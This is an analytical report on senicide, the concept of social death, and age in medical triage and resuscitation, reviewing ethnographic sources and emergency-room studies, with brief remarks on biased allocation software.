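# Old Age and Scarce Life Support: Senicide, Pandemic Triage and Medical Allocation by AI

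## What triage, senicide and social death mean

Some societies have accepted the killing of old people, or have left them to die, once they could no longer work or keep up with the group. During the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, in spring 2020, some old people in Spain and the United Kingdom died without hospital care that might have saved them. One possible link is that a community first comes to see certain old people as people whose lives are already over, and then denies them what keeps them alive, whether that is food and shelter or a ventilator. Software now helps to decide who gets scarce treatment. If the same judgement got into a program's rules or training data, it could affect far more patients than any one doctor or village ever did.

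This hypothesis may be partly wrong. Killing someone differs from failing to treat them, and a doctor who gives the last bed to a younger patient may have no opinion about the worth of the older patient's life. The hypothesis also depends heavily on a few terms that writers use loosely.

### Senicide

Senicide, which some writers call geronticide, is the killing of old people, or their abandonment to die, as a custom or accepted practice. Because the killing must be customary or accepted, a son who murders his father for the inheritance has not committed senicide if his neighbours would condemn him for it.

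Güth, McMillan and Battegay (2025), in *Uncovering the “Hidden” Relationship Between Old Age Assisted Dying*, trace senicide to a judgement by the community, the old person or both that the old person no longer contributes, which makes ending the life seem justifiable. The three physicians also suggest that assisted dying in old age could become a modern variant of senicide if the wish not to be a burden weighs too heavily in the request. Extending the term this way seems a stretch for this report, because assisted dying begins with a request from the person who will die, while the refusal of a scarce ventilator begins with a shortage and often overrides what the patient wants.

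Their account of usefulness is still relevant because in it people reclassify the living person before killing them. Brennan, in *Social Death*, describes a similar attitude in some non-Western societies, where people regard the old and infirm as socially dead once they no longer seem to contribute to the lives of others. Whether this attitude led to killing in a given society is a question for the ethnographic record.

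### Social death

Social death means treating a person who is still biologically alive as no longer a living member of society. The term has two separate histories, one in hospitals and one in the study of slavery.

The hospital history of social death begins in the 1960s, when the American sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described how staff and relatives withdraw from a person they expect to die. LibreTexts' *Death and Dying*, a textbook chapter, lists several signs of this, such as ignoring the patient, talking as if he or she were not in the room, and making decisions without asking. Another sociologist, David Sudnow, gave a stricter definition in 1967, which is quoted in *But My Mom Still Blinks when I Talk to Her*, an article on end-of-life decisions in intensive care. He held that social death begins when staff treat the patient "essentially as a corpse", though the patient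 may still be biologically alive. He had watched staff do this, for example by getting relatives to permit an autopsy before an old patient had died.

In 1991 Michael Mulkay and John Ernst extended the idea of social death beyond the hospital. Caswell and O'Connor, in *Agency in the context of social death*, use their definition, "the cessation of the individual person as an active agent in others' lives". By this definition, a person can be socially dead without being in hospital or physically failing, and can be socially dead to some people but not to others. An old woman with dementia may be socially dead to some of her family while she has an active social life among her peers. Caswell and O'Connor add that many frail old people, and many people with dementia, are not socially dead to anyone who matters to them.

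The sociologist Orlando Patterson used "social death" in a different sense in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of sixty-six slaveholding societies. He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation is the loss of everything a person has by birth: parents, kin, ancestors, a place in a community. Masters cut people off from those relationships, then brought them into the masters' world as persons who belonged nowhere else.

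The two senses of social death differ. Slaveholders imposed social death on captives by force and then used their labour. In the hospital sense, people who have been full members of a society lose their standing near the end of life, usually without violence and often without anyone intending it. The comparison between senicide and triage uses the hospital sense.

One objection to Patterson does carry over. The historian Brown argues in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* that scholars have mistaken a theoretical abstraction for a description of how enslaved people lived. He opens with the death of a much-loved captive woman aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. The other captive women mourned her with their own rite, protested when the crew sent them below before they had finished, and won the right for several of them to watch her burial at sea. Their captors'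 view of them did not determine how they saw one another. An old person whom a hospital has written off may likewise be at the centre of a family.

For an everyday example, *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* (Williams, Sullivan and Victor, 2025) reports interviews with five Canadians whose husbands or wives had moved into nursing homes. Christine's husband had lived in one for almost a year, and she compared the change to a bereavement: "you're not a couple anymore. You're single". Andrew spent four days a week at his wife's nursing home, where he fed her, changed her and walked with her hand in hand, and he still thought of himself as married. The researchers chose these five people because the move had distressed them, so such a small sample cannot show how common either response is. But Christine had not neglected her husband, which shows that a family can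 feel someone has gone without denying that person anything.

There is some evidence that social death can lead to worse care. Schweda and Jongsma (2022), in *Death in Advance*, criticise the habit of calling dementia a living death. Most people with dementia remain aware of their surroundings to some degree and respond to other people, and using the metaphor dismisses the rest of their lives. Schweda and Jongsma also cite studies in which professional carers who believed patients had no inner life talked to them less and gave them poorer care. Those studies concern everyday nursing, not the refusal of life support.

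It is harder to establish whether social death leads to poor treatment or follows from it. According to *But My Mom Still Blinks when I Talk to Her*, social death can be self-fulfilling, because institutions separate people from society and others then treat that separation as a sign that they are undeserving. If doctors in 2020 thought of care-home residents as people whose lives were over, that view may have resulted from years of poor provision rather than caused it. Borgstrom (2017) argues in *Social Death* that unequal treatment of patients whom staff see as good as dead does not necessarily come from prejudice in individual doctors and nurses, who work within systems that support such decisions. This point is also relevant to software. Borgstrom also warns that the concept of social death has so many uses that it can become unclear, and that it often assumes a person must be able to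 act independently to count as a person.

A judgement about a patient's social life is not always neglect. Some people say in advance that they would not want life support if they could no longer recognise or answer anyone. *But My Mom Still Blinks when I Talk to Her* accepts the loss of social interaction as a reason to stop treatment when stopping reflects the patient's known wishes, but warns clinicians against acting on their own impression that this interaction has been lost. In the article's example, a family believes an old woman opens her eyes at the sound of their voices, while the medical team considers the movement spontaneous.

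### Triage

Triage is the choice of which patients to treat first, or at all, when there is not enough care for everyone who needs it. Emergency departments do this every day, as when a nurse sends a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a sprained ankle, who waits but still sees a doctor. In normal times, admission to intensive care depends instead on whether the treatment would help the patient and whether the patient wants it. The cohort study *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity* describes a hospital where the patient, the family and the physician discuss these questions together. When beds run short, they still have this conversation, but patients who stand to gain more may get priority, and a person whom the unit would have admitted a month earlier may not get a bed.

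Crisis standards of care are rules that replace normal practice when a disaster exhausts medical resources. Clinicians still owe each patient the best care they can reasonably give, but the rules tell them how to divide limited resources. In the United States, state governments or hospital committees write these rules. Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) note in *Winning the Lottery* that there is no federal standard and protocols vary widely between states and hospital systems, so the same patient could have high priority in one place and low priority in another. Researchers often compare protocols on simulated patients, as Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do for ventilator allocation in *Simulating crisis triage*.

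Three terms describe what can happen to a patient under such rules. Withholding means not starting a treatment, such as ventilation. Withdrawing means stopping a treatment that has begun, which doctors also do in normal times when the treatment no longer helps or the patient no longer wants it. Reallocation, which lawyers and ethicists also call ex-post triage, is a form of withdrawing in which a doctor takes a ventilator from a patient who still wants it and may still benefit, and gives it to someone with better prospects. It is the most disputed of the three because some people regard it as killing and others as letting die.

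Triage rules commonly use two scales to rank patients. One, the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), measures how badly six organ systems are failing: the lungs, the blood's ability to clot, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys. Each system gets 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient. The score does not include age. Intensive care specialists devised it in the 1990s to describe the course of an illness, and its use for ranking patients came later.

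A frailty scale rates how dependent a person was before the present illness. The best known is the nine-point Clinical Frailty Scale, on which 1 means very fit and 9 means terminally ill. Someone in the middle of the scale needs help with heavy housework or transport, and someone at 7 depends on others for washing and dressing. The rater is supposed to judge the patient's condition a couple of weeks before the illness began, not their condition on arrival. The scale does not include age, but frailty becomes much more common as people grow older.

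### Four ways in which age enters a decision

An age limit excludes everyone above a stated age or gives them lower priority, whatever their health. For example, a unit that admits nobody over 80 turns away a fit 81-year-old. Critics objected to the age criterion in Italian intensive care guidance. The review *Ageism against older adults in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises an editorial which argued that it is ageist to base decisions on age alone, and that frailty, other illnesses and everyday functioning are better measures.

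A milder rule of the same kind gives older patients a worse score without excluding them. The cohort study *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality* describes one such system, proposed by Douglas White, an American intensive care physician and ethicist, and his colleagues. It has three aims: to save the most lives, to save the most life-years (the years that patients are likely to live if treated), and to give everyone an equal chance to live through the stages of life. Each aim has a four-point scale, and a higher total means a lower priority. The scale for life's stages depends on age, so age alone can put three points between two equally ill patients. The argument for this is that a 25-year-old who dies has missed most of what an 80-year-old has already had, not that an old person's life is worth less.

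When age is a tie-breaker, it matters only if everything else is equal. If a 45-year-old and a 78-year-old have the same score and only one ventilator is free, the 45-year-old gets it. How often age decides the outcome depends on how often ties occur, and a scale with few possible totals produces many of them.

Age can also serve as a predictor of a patient's chance of survival. A model might combine age with blood pressure, oxygen level and kidney function to estimate the risk of death, and a healthy 75-year-old could then rank above a very sick 50-year-old. Age is one factor among several if the model predicts survival to the end of the hospital stay, but it matters most if the model predicts how many years a patient has left to live, because old people have fewer years ahead even when they recover completely.

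Age can also enter a decision through a proxy, a variable such as frailty or residence in a care home that carries information about age without naming it. A rule about care homes can fall almost entirely on old people without mentioning age. *Discounted Deaths* (Rubio‐Mengual and Villar Baile, 2022) argues that the people who died in Madrid's nursing homes between March and May 2020 had first been excluded from the help available under the health emergency. Age can itself be a proxy, and one system can use both kinds. *From bare life and necropolitics to a feminist care ethic* (Simmonds, 2024) describes age as a proxy for health in British decisions during the first wave, meaning that age was used in place of an assessment of the patient.

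We cannot infer motive from any of these four routes alone. A frailty score may reflect an honest estimate of who will survive or a low opinion of dependent people, and the number on the chart would be the same. *But My Mom Still Blinks when I Talk to Her* recommends standard criteria, applied by a committee separate from the treating team, to protect against doctors' unspoken judgements of social worth. Software could offer similar protection if its criteria were good. But the criteria, or the past decisions on which developers trained a model, may already contain those judgements.

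### What would count as evidence

The cases that bear on the hypothesis are customs, an incident, guidelines, a law, software in daily use, and experiments. Knowledge of the customs comes largely from travellers and ethnographers, some of whom repeated secondhand accounts. A guideline records what an authority wanted doctors to do, which may not be what they did. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, for example, published triage guidance for the pandemic, but according to *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity* it never officially came into force, partly because shortages varied by region and partly because of the possible political consequences. Software that hospitals and care agencies already use affects real people, while experiments on language models (AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language)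 usually concern invented patients.

For the hypothesis to hold in any of these cases, there should be some sign that the people in charge regarded the old as already lost before denying them care, and that this view made a difference that prognosis and the shortage cannot explain. A higher death rate among the old is not enough, because COVID-19 killed old people at far higher rates even when they received full treatment.

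## Customs of killing or abandoning the old, and how well they are attested

Ethnographers have described customs of killing or abandoning old people in several parts of the world. Their descriptions are much better evidence than the famous stories, many of which are legends, but they contain little detail. Most come from books that describe a whole people and cover old age in a few lines. Those lines seldom explain how the community regarded the person before the death, which the comparison with social death depends on.

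### How common the customs were

Leo Simmons, an American sociologist, made the first large comparison in *The Role of the Aged in Primitive Society* (1945). He searched what travellers and ethnographers had written about 71 societies, ranging from the Polar Inuit and the Ashanti to the Aztecs and the ancient Hebrews. In a later article, *Aging in Primitive Societies*, he said that writers had reported violent deaths imposed on the aged by custom in nearly a third of the 71. He also conjectured that every group had probably abandoned its helpless members at some time in its history.

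Later researchers arrived at lower figures for killing. Anthony Glascock, an American anthropologist, compared societies around the world, first with Susan Feinman in 1981 and then alone in "Decrepitude and Death-Hastening" (1982). Sokolovsky's encyclopedia article *Status of Older People* reports that Glascock found killing of the aged in about one-fifth of his sample, and some form of nonsupportive treatment in 84 percent. The larger figure covers much milder treatment than killing, so it is not a rate of senicide. *Gerontocide*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations, reports that of some 95 societies compared, 13 killed infirm old people and 9 abandoned them or left them exposed. The entry gives no source for the comparison, so its coding cannot be checked.

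In 2023 the German writer Raimund Pousset pooled several collections, including those of Simmons and Glascock, and counted 162 peoples for whom someone had reported the custom. The total does not come with the number of peoples studied, and it would grow with more reading even if the custom were rare.

On these figures, between one society in seven and one in three killed some of its old people by custom, and many more societies withdrew support from some of theirs. The range is wide partly because the researchers used different samples and definitions, and partly because of how they treated sources that don't mention such killing.

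Simmons's data have many gaps. He scored each trait from 0, if the sources definitely indicated its absence, to 3, if it was dominant or socially important, and gave no score where the sources had no information. Rudmin (2006), in *Cross-Cultural Correlates of the Ownership of Private Property*, reused the scores and counted the gaps. Each society could have 112 scores in the 1945 study, 56 for old men and 56 for old women. The best-covered people, the Iban of Borneo, lacked 40 of them, and the Menomini of North America lacked 100. Rudmin removed duplicates and societies without data on property, which left 63. Only 36 of these had a score for whether people assaulted or killed the old, and only 33 or 34 for whether they abandoned them.

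Nearly a third of 71 is a little over twenty societies, so if only about forty had any information on the point, perhaps half of those had the custom. The true share is probably well below half, since travellers were more likely to record that people killed the old than that they did not, but nobody can work it out from these sources.

Rudmin also found that seven of Simmons's names, among them the Berbers, the Tuareg and the Arawak, referred to clusters of related peoples, so he had to work out from the bibliography which people the ethnographer had visited. He had misidentified three of them in an earlier paper. He dropped the Inuit of Labrador and of Point Barrow because they duplicated the Polar Inuit, and neighbouring peoples who share a custom are not independent evidence for it. Maxwell, an anthropologist who studied the status of elders in Polynesia, called Simmons's book "methodologically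 faulty". Sokolovsky agrees that the flaws are serious but still considers it a vital resource. That seems fair, since the book is good evidence that the customs existed, though poor evidence of how common they were.

### What protected old people

Simmons wrote that property rights had been "lifesavers for the aged", and Rudmin's figures support this for abandonment. Where old people owned property, others were much less likely to abandon them, with a correlation of about −0.6 for both men and women. For killing, the correlation was never stronger than −0.23 and never statistically significant. Abandonment therefore looks like a risk of life in poor, mobile societies, as one would expect where people had to move camp to find food. The conditions behind killing are less clear, although with so few societies in the sample, a real link between property and killing could easily have gone undetected.

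Baker and Jacobsen (2024), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, used the same data but got a different result on property. Because the sample was small and had many missing values, the two economists combined Simmons's scores into indices. Good treatment of the old correlated with their giving knowledge and advice (0.43) and with their direct contribution to production (0.38), but hardly at all with an index of property rights, trade and use of money (0.05). Rudmin had measured what the old themselves owned, while Baker and Jacobsen measured how far the whole economy ran on property and trade. The two results are compatible, since an old person could own little in a society where property was common, but the difference shows how much the findings depend on how a researcher combines the scores.

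Robert Maxwell studied the motives for such killings with several colleagues, in the 1983 paper "The Motive of Geronticide" and in comparative work with Philip Silverman on the respect that societies show to the old. In Sokolovsky's summary of the statistical studies, old people fared better where they controlled administration and gave counsel. A reputation for supernatural power could put them in danger, since a person who could cure might also harm. In coastal Kenya, the founder of a rescue centre near Malindi has said that attackers kill more than 400 old people a year, and there are reports of "greedy" children who accuse their parents of witchcraft. These killings count as senicide only if the neighbours accept the accusation as a good reason, and the founder's estimate is not evidence of that.

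In 1981 the anthropologists Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell proposed that the position of the old depends on the balance between what they contribute and the burden they place on others, and also on how much they control that others want. Sokolovsky notes that nobody has tested this across a large sample of societies. It also leaves out teaching, which Simmons thought decisive. He saw no biological guarantee that children would look after their parents, and held that each society had to train its young to do it.

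### Honoured while active, abandoned when helpless

A society could revere its elders and also kill some of them. Few societies in Glascock's comparison treated all their old people alike, and support often existed alongside what he called death-hastening. He explained this by dividing the old into two groups.

People usually entered old age in their forties or fifties, when their social or economic role changed. This happened when grandchildren arrived, a woman passed menopause or a man gave up the heaviest work, and rarely because of illness or senility. Most old people, whom Glascock called intact, could look after themselves and had knowledge, kin and authority.

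Many societies also recognised a later condition, in which a person could barely manage the most basic tasks. Glascock called such people decrepit. They could lose their status dramatically, and the people whom relatives neglected, abandoned or killed were mostly those already considered decrepit. An old man might therefore be respected as an elder for twenty years, then lose that respect once he declined into this condition.

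Simmons noted that different peoples had names for the last stage of life, such as "overaged", the "useless stage" or the "sleeping period". He believed that every society recognised a point after which further life had no worth, and that societies differed only over when it came. He also thought the useless period was largely social and cultural, so a society could bring it forward or put it off. The Incas, for example, put it off with a law that made old people who were unfit for other work serve as scarecrows in the fields.

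The clearest ethnographic match for social death comes from Niue, a Polynesian island that the anthropologist Judith Barker studied. Her account, "Between Humans and Ghosts", describes villagers who respected vigorous elders but neglected decrepit ones, whom they thought of as already close to the dead. A psychology textbook from OpenWA draws on Barker for a general contrast between the "young-old", whom many societies respect and sometimes venerate, and the "old-old", whom people may regard as a burden and sometimes leave to die, kill or expect to kill themselves.

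Glascock's distinction is the best support in this literature for the idea that reclassification precedes neglect, but a simpler explanation is that severe physical decline could cause both the reclassification and the killing. A band that has to cross the tundra cannot carry someone who cannot walk, however it classifies that person, and in that case reclassification would not help explain the killing. The ethnographies mostly describe customs and do not follow individuals over time, so researchers can rarely use them to tell the two explanations apart.

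Physical decline was not the only factor. Simmons found that property secured care for its owners "even in feeble hands", and that some people kept their powers and privileges after becoming senile. Two equally helpless people could meet different ends because one owned cattle. This suggests that standing was itself a cause, though standing here included wealth and family as well as whether others still saw the person as alive. Because the group's survival was sometimes at stake, the killers need not have thought little of the person they killed.

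### A death among the Labrador Inuit

Simmons quotes a fairly detailed case from E. W. Hawkes's 1916 study of the Labrador Inuit. Hawkes wrote that they treated their old people with great respect, but that this did not prevent them from "putting the old folks out of the way" when life became a burden to them.

According to Hawkes, the killing usually followed the wish of the old person, and people regarded it as proof of devotion. His word "usually" allows that some old people were killed without asking for it. The reason he gives is that the old person found life a burden, and the passage mentions no famine or ceremony. He also reports a belief that those who died a voluntary and violent death went to a higher place near the Aurora Borealis, where they spent their time "playing football with a walrus head" among other courageous souls.

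This fits social death badly, because nobody had stopped treating the old person as an agent. The person's wish counted, the family showed devotion by carrying it out, and the community expected him or her to go on existing in good company. Simmons reports similar things elsewhere. Some old people insisted on fixing the day and naming the favourite child who should do it, and in many reports the relatives wanted to give up the custom before the old did. TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* cites an anthropological study of voluntary death among the Chukchi of Siberia, in which the old person makes the request. The Chukchi old also had some standing. According to Baker and Jacobsen, they built up their own herds, and a taboo on reindeer milk for the young left more of it for them.

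There is reason to doubt how free such consent was. Simmons writes that a dignified death was possible in some societies and "nearly obligatory" in others, and old people would find it hard not to make a request that was expected of them. Outsiders also tended to learn about consent from the relatives, who had a strong motive to report it. The Labrador account comes entirely from one ethnographer, and Simmons had so little other material on these people that 67 of their 112 scores are missing.

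Simmons found reports of a distinct honour in only about half of the groups that killed their old. He thought that glory required an unusual combination of hardship, belief in an afterlife, precedent, an audience and a person with the courage to act before senility set in. For most people in most societies, he concluded, a long-delayed death in old age was degrading. If social death preceded senicide anywhere, it most likely did so in the other half of the groups, but the sources record the least about what people in those groups thought.

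### Practice, legend and slander

The evidence for the best-known examples varies greatly in quality. Inuit abandonment is among the better attested, though the popular picture of an old person set adrift on an ice floe is misleading. Inuit groups did leave old people behind to die, but rarely outside famines, and the last known case dates from 1939. According to Simmons, when a people had to move on, relatives usually left the old person with water, food, some fuel and a lighted fire. Many old people urged their families to go, explaining that they had done the same to their own parents. However, Anja Schulte, who reviewed the sources on native North America in 2001, found a great deal of hearsay and uncredited copying, along with some positive evidence that could support serious study.

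Thalaikoothal, in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, is the main present-day example. Relatives give an infirm old person a long oil bath early in the morning and then large amounts of coconut water, which cause death within a day or two. The practice is illegal but has long been covertly accepted in some southern districts. It drew wide attention in 2010, when an 80-year-old man discovered what his family intended and fled to another relative. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2013 that it happened dozens or perhaps hundreds of times a year, and the legal scholar Pyali Chatterjee was still writing about it as a problem for Indian law in 2023. There is no serious doubt that the practice exists, but the number of deaths is very uncertain, because the death of a frail old person after a fever attracts little suspicion and families have no reason to report it.

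Ubasute, the supposed Japanese custom of carrying an old woman up a mountain and leaving her there, is a legend. In one version the mother snaps twigs as her son carries her, so that he can find his way home. According to the Kodansha encyclopedia of Japan, ubasute never seems to have been a common custom, and the folklorist Kunio Yanagita traced the story to Buddhist mythology from India. Korea has a similar tale of "Goryeo burial", which folklorists trace to Chinese and Japanese stories.

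The Swedish ättestupa, or "kin precipice", is a cliff from which old people are supposed to have jumped or been thrown once they could no longer support themselves. Several real cliffs have the name. The historian Birgitta Odén examined the tradition in 1996 and concluded that the practice had never existed. One source of the tradition is the Icelandic *Gautreks saga*, where it appears in a comic story about a family of misers in the backwoods.

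In eastern Serbia the equivalent is lapot, in which a family kills an aged parent with an axe or a stick in front of the whole village. A Serbian scholar writing in 1918 recorded that people put corn mush on the victim's head so that the corn, not the family, would be the killer. He suspected that the legend came from stories about the Romans, who were said to have killed men over fifty because they had no military value. Folklorists know a related tale from many countries, in which a son hides his father from a law that condemns the old, the father's advice solves a serious problem, and people give up the killing. Such tales put the custom in the past and condemn it in the end. They suggest that the tellers valued the old, but they are not evidence that the tellers' ancestors killed old people.

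The standard collection for Greece and Rome is in Tim Parkin's *Old Age in the Roman World* (2003), which sets out eighteen cases of senicide that ancient people believed in. Only two concern Greeks and one concerns Romans, while the other fifteen concern other peoples. In the best-known Greek story, the inhabitants of the island of Keos, besieged by the Athenians and short of food, reportedly voted that everyone over sixty should drink hemlock. The story survives in many versions, which is a reason to doubt it. A Roman proverb mentioned sixty-year-olds and a bridge, and Roman scholars disagreed over whether it referred to drowning old men in the Tiber or to pushing them off the gangway where citizens voted.

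The reports about foreigners are more lurid. Laudator Temporis Acti's *Senicide, Part I* (2012), a post on a blog about classical literature, gathers several. Herodotus wrote in the fifth century BC that when a man of the Massagetae, a people of Central Asia, grew very old, his family killed him together with some livestock, then boiled and ate the meat. They thought this the happiest death, and mourned a man who died of illness because he had not lived to be killed. Among the Padaei of India, he wrote, a sick man's closest friends killed and ate him even if he denied being ill. Pomponius Mela, a Roman geographer, told a similar story about Indians about five centuries later, which Solinus then copied with small changes.

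So the three ancient authors should not be counted as three witnesses. Herodotus was describing peoples at the far edge of what Greeks knew, and saying that they killed and ate their parents was a convenient way to show how foreign they were. Some details may still be true, and some of these peoples may have killed their old. But the account of the Padaei, in which a man's friends declare him lost while he protests that he is well, illustrates the hypothesis more neatly than any other in the ancient record and is also among the least reliable.

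### Whether the killing continues in modern institutions

The criminologist Mike Brogden argues in *Geronticide* (2001) that killing old people, with or without their consent, has been a feature of many societies from the earliest to the present, including our own. In his view, societies have always regarded the old as a residual group, less productive than others, and the killing has moved out of sight into private homes and care institutions. The book begins and ends with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering fifteen of his patients.

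Brogden is right that concealment proves little. Families in Tamil Nadu conceal thalaikoothal too, at least from the police. And if people in the past treated the old according to their productivity, that idea probably survives in societies that retire people at 65.

The objection is that Brogden stretches the word "senicide" to cover very different things. Shipman deceived his colleagues and his patients' families, who were horrified when they learned the truth, but in a village that practises thalaikoothal the neighbours may know and approve. Senicide requires that approval, which Shipman never had. Brogden's own term, geronticide, is looser, and some writers use it for any killing of an old person. On that definition his claim is true but not very informative, since people of every age have been murdered in every period. He also includes euthanasia, which is as much of a stretch as the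 link Güth and colleagues draw between senicide and assisted dying.

Neglect in care homes is hard to classify. Inspectors and courts punish it when they find it, which counts against calling it a custom. But a government can pay for too few staff for years, knowing that residents suffer as a result, and voters can tolerate this. That is a kind of acceptance, but of a risk rather than a killing. The term "senicide" would fit only if those in charge knew that particular residents would die without help, could have sent it, and thought it acceptable not to.

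## Who was resuscitated in American emergency rooms

Unlike the ethnographers of senicide, two sociologists who worked in American emergency rooms could watch the whole sequence from judgement to death, because it took only minutes. Staff formed an idea of who a patient was, usually someone they had never met, and decided how hard to try to restart the heart.

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines chest compressions with artificial breathing. Hospital staff add drugs and, for a few abnormal heart rhythms, electric shocks. If the heart does not restart, doctors have a good deal of discretion over when to stop trying.

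### Sudnow's observations in the 1960s

The sociologist David Sudnow, who defined social death as the treatment of a living patient as a corpse, did the fieldwork for *Passing On* (1967) at a public West Coast hospital that mainly served the poor and at a private hospital in the Midwest. He concluded that when patients arrived without a heartbeat, whether staff tried to revive them depended partly on the patients' perceived social standing.

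In his best-known example, a young child arrived one evening with no detectable heartbeat, pulse or breathing, and a large team of doctors and nurses revived the child for eleven hours. Shortly after the child arrived, an old person came in with the same signs. Staff pronounced that patient dead almost immediately, without trying to revive them.

Presumed character mattered as well as age. Sudnow advised anyone expecting a heart attack to "keep yourself well-dressed and your breath clean". Alcohol on the breath marked a patient as a drinker, and staff made less effort for people whose way of life they disapproved of.

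Comparing the child with the old person is a poor experiment because two patients with the same signs on arrival can have quite different chances. As Brummell, Seymour and Higginbottom (2016) note in *Cardio pulmonary resuscitation decisions in the emergency department*, a child's heart usually stops because of low oxygen and low blood pressure, and a long attempt may succeed. Sudnow's advice about clean breath is harder to explain by such medical differences.

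### Protocols and legal duties

By the 1990s many people in emergency medicine thought Sudnow's account was out of date. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had discovered that pressing on the closed chest could keep blood moving, and emergency services had adopted the technique. Timmermans (1995) traced this history in his doctoral dissertation, *Saving lives*. By then, written protocols told staff which steps to take and in what order.

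Lawmakers pushed hospitals both to attempt resuscitation and to respect patients who refused it. In 1987 *Life-Sustaining Technologies and the Elderly*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described physicians who avoided writing do-not-resuscitate orders because they feared legal liability, and many others who did not discuss the question with their patients. In 1990 Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which the President's Council on Bioethics later described as formally ratifying a consensus in favour of advance directives, documents in which people state their wishes before they lose the ability to decide.

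The sociologist Stefan Timmermans asked to observe resuscitations in this new setting. The head of one hospital's human subjects committee agreed but expected him to find little of interest. Timmermans (1998) recalled in *Will they give him their all?*, an article for general readers, that he was told, "We just follow the protocols."

### Timmermans's 112 attempts

*When Death Isn't Dead* (1999) describes how Timmermans spent fourteen months in the emergency departments of two Midwestern trauma centres. The hospitals paged him along with the resuscitation team, and he attended 112 resuscitation attempts, about half of those made in that period. He concentrated on people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital for medical reasons. He usually stood at the foot of the patient and took notes, though he sometimes fetched drugs or blankets, helped to lift a patient, or told staff which drug came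 next. He also interviewed 42 health care workers.

Only one of the 112 patients walked out of the hospital. Eleven were in a stable condition when the resuscitation attempt ended, but several of those died within days. Such a low survival rate was normal for the time, since the American Heart Association estimated that at most 1 to 3 percent of such patients lived to go home.

Because survival was so rare, Timmermans paid most attention to how hard staff tried to resuscitate patients. They generally tried less aggressively with older patients. One physician would have been very aggressive with a 40-year-old after a massive heart attack, but perhaps not with a 90-year-old in the same condition. A nurse said that people in their seventies and eighties "have lived their lives". Douglas White's triage system gives younger patients priority on similar grounds, but only when there is not enough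 treatment for everyone. In the cases Timmermans recounts, no other patient was waiting for the resources the old person would have used.

Four to eight staff usually took part in a resuscitation attempt, but Timmermans counted 23 in the room for a nine-month-old baby. For patients they valued highly, doctors often placed a line into a large vein in the neck, and respiratory therapists repeatedly checked that the breathing tube was inflating the lungs. The protocol called for these steps in every case, but staff were often less diligent about them with other patients. A respiratory therapist who had helped resuscitate a well-liked senior employee of the hospital thought the team had followed the usual routine but had felt more urgency than they would for a 98-year-old from a nursing home.

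Staff made the least effort to resuscitate people who were very old or seriously ill, whose deaths they saw as a blessing, and drunks and drug addicts, whose deaths they saw as deserved. While trying to resuscitate a man who had overdosed on heroin, they wore two pairs of gloves, avoided touching him and joked about their trouble finding a vein.

With patients like these, the physician often announced the time of death in advance. At 7.55 the physician would tell the team that the patient was going to be dead at 8.05, then leave to do paperwork or talk to the family. The team stopped at exactly 8.05. In two other cases, staff telephoned the coroner before anyone had pronounced the patient dead.

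This is close to Sudnow's definition of social death, but these patients' hearts had already stopped. The announcement came before they were officially declared dead, but many may already have been biologically dead.

Protocols had not ended the differences in treatment, because a protocol can require staff to insert a tube without ensuring that they check it carefully. Legal duties had changed how staff acted on a low opinion of a patient. In Sudnow's day they could pronounce an old patient dead at the door, while in the 1990s they had to attempt resuscitation but could make the attempt short and half-hearted. Timmermans called one of the four patterns of resuscitation he identified "legal" and another "elite".

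In *Social Death as Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a paper on the same observations, Timmermans (1998) went further and argued that the changes had "fostered social inequality in death and dying". His evidence cannot support that claim. Sudnow had worked in different hospitals and left no comparable count of resuscitation attempts, so nobody can say whether the inequality had grown. The observations do show that it persisted after reforms that many people expected to end it.

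### How a low expectation can confirm itself

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. When emergency room staff learn that a patient is very old or comes from a nursing home, they expect the patient to die, so they work with less care and stop sooner. The patient dies, which seems to confirm that the attempt was hopeless, and staff expect the same of the next similar patient.

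Timmermans saw staff explain away signs of life that ought to have broken the circle. When a monitor showed an irregular heartbeat in the heroin user, the physician in charge replied, "This machine has an imagination of its own." Another physician told a nurse who had heard heart tones that she should not have listened. Staff called other signs reflexes that would soon disappear, and considered colleagues who noticed them inexperienced.

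Some of these dismissals may have been medically sound. A heart can show electrical activity on a monitor without pumping blood, and patients in that state seldom recover. Ignoring heart tones is much harder to defend, because they suggest that the heart is moving.

The circle is also hard for staff to notice. Suppose a full effort would save three patients in a hundred and a half-hearted one saves one. Two patients then die because staff expected them to, and 97 would have died anyway. Staff who make only half-hearted attempts see 99 deaths and cannot tell which two patients could have been saved, and neither could a computer model trained on their records.

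For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, experts estimated whether patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support might otherwise have recovered. Nobody could check these estimates. The experts had also developed their judgement without being able to check predictions like these, so experience may not have corrected any mistaken expectations.

### The case that staff were following prognosis

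Staff may make shorter attempts on old patients simply because old patients are much less likely to survive. One reason is the heart's rhythm. A defibrillator can correct ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering of the heart muscle, but it is useless when the heart has no electrical activity. In the Japanese registry data analysed in *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* (Suzuki, Mizuno and colleagues, 2024), 32 percent of patients in their thirties were in ventricular fibrillation, compared with 6.5 percent of those in their eighties and 3.6 percent of those aged 90 or more.

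*Influences on the duration and success of out-of-hospital resuscitation of geriatric patients*, a German study, found that even among patients over 80, the older ones were less likely to regain a heartbeat or survive with good brain function. Doctors also stopped resuscitation sooner when a patient had been in poor health beforehand, as one would expect if they were judging prognosis.

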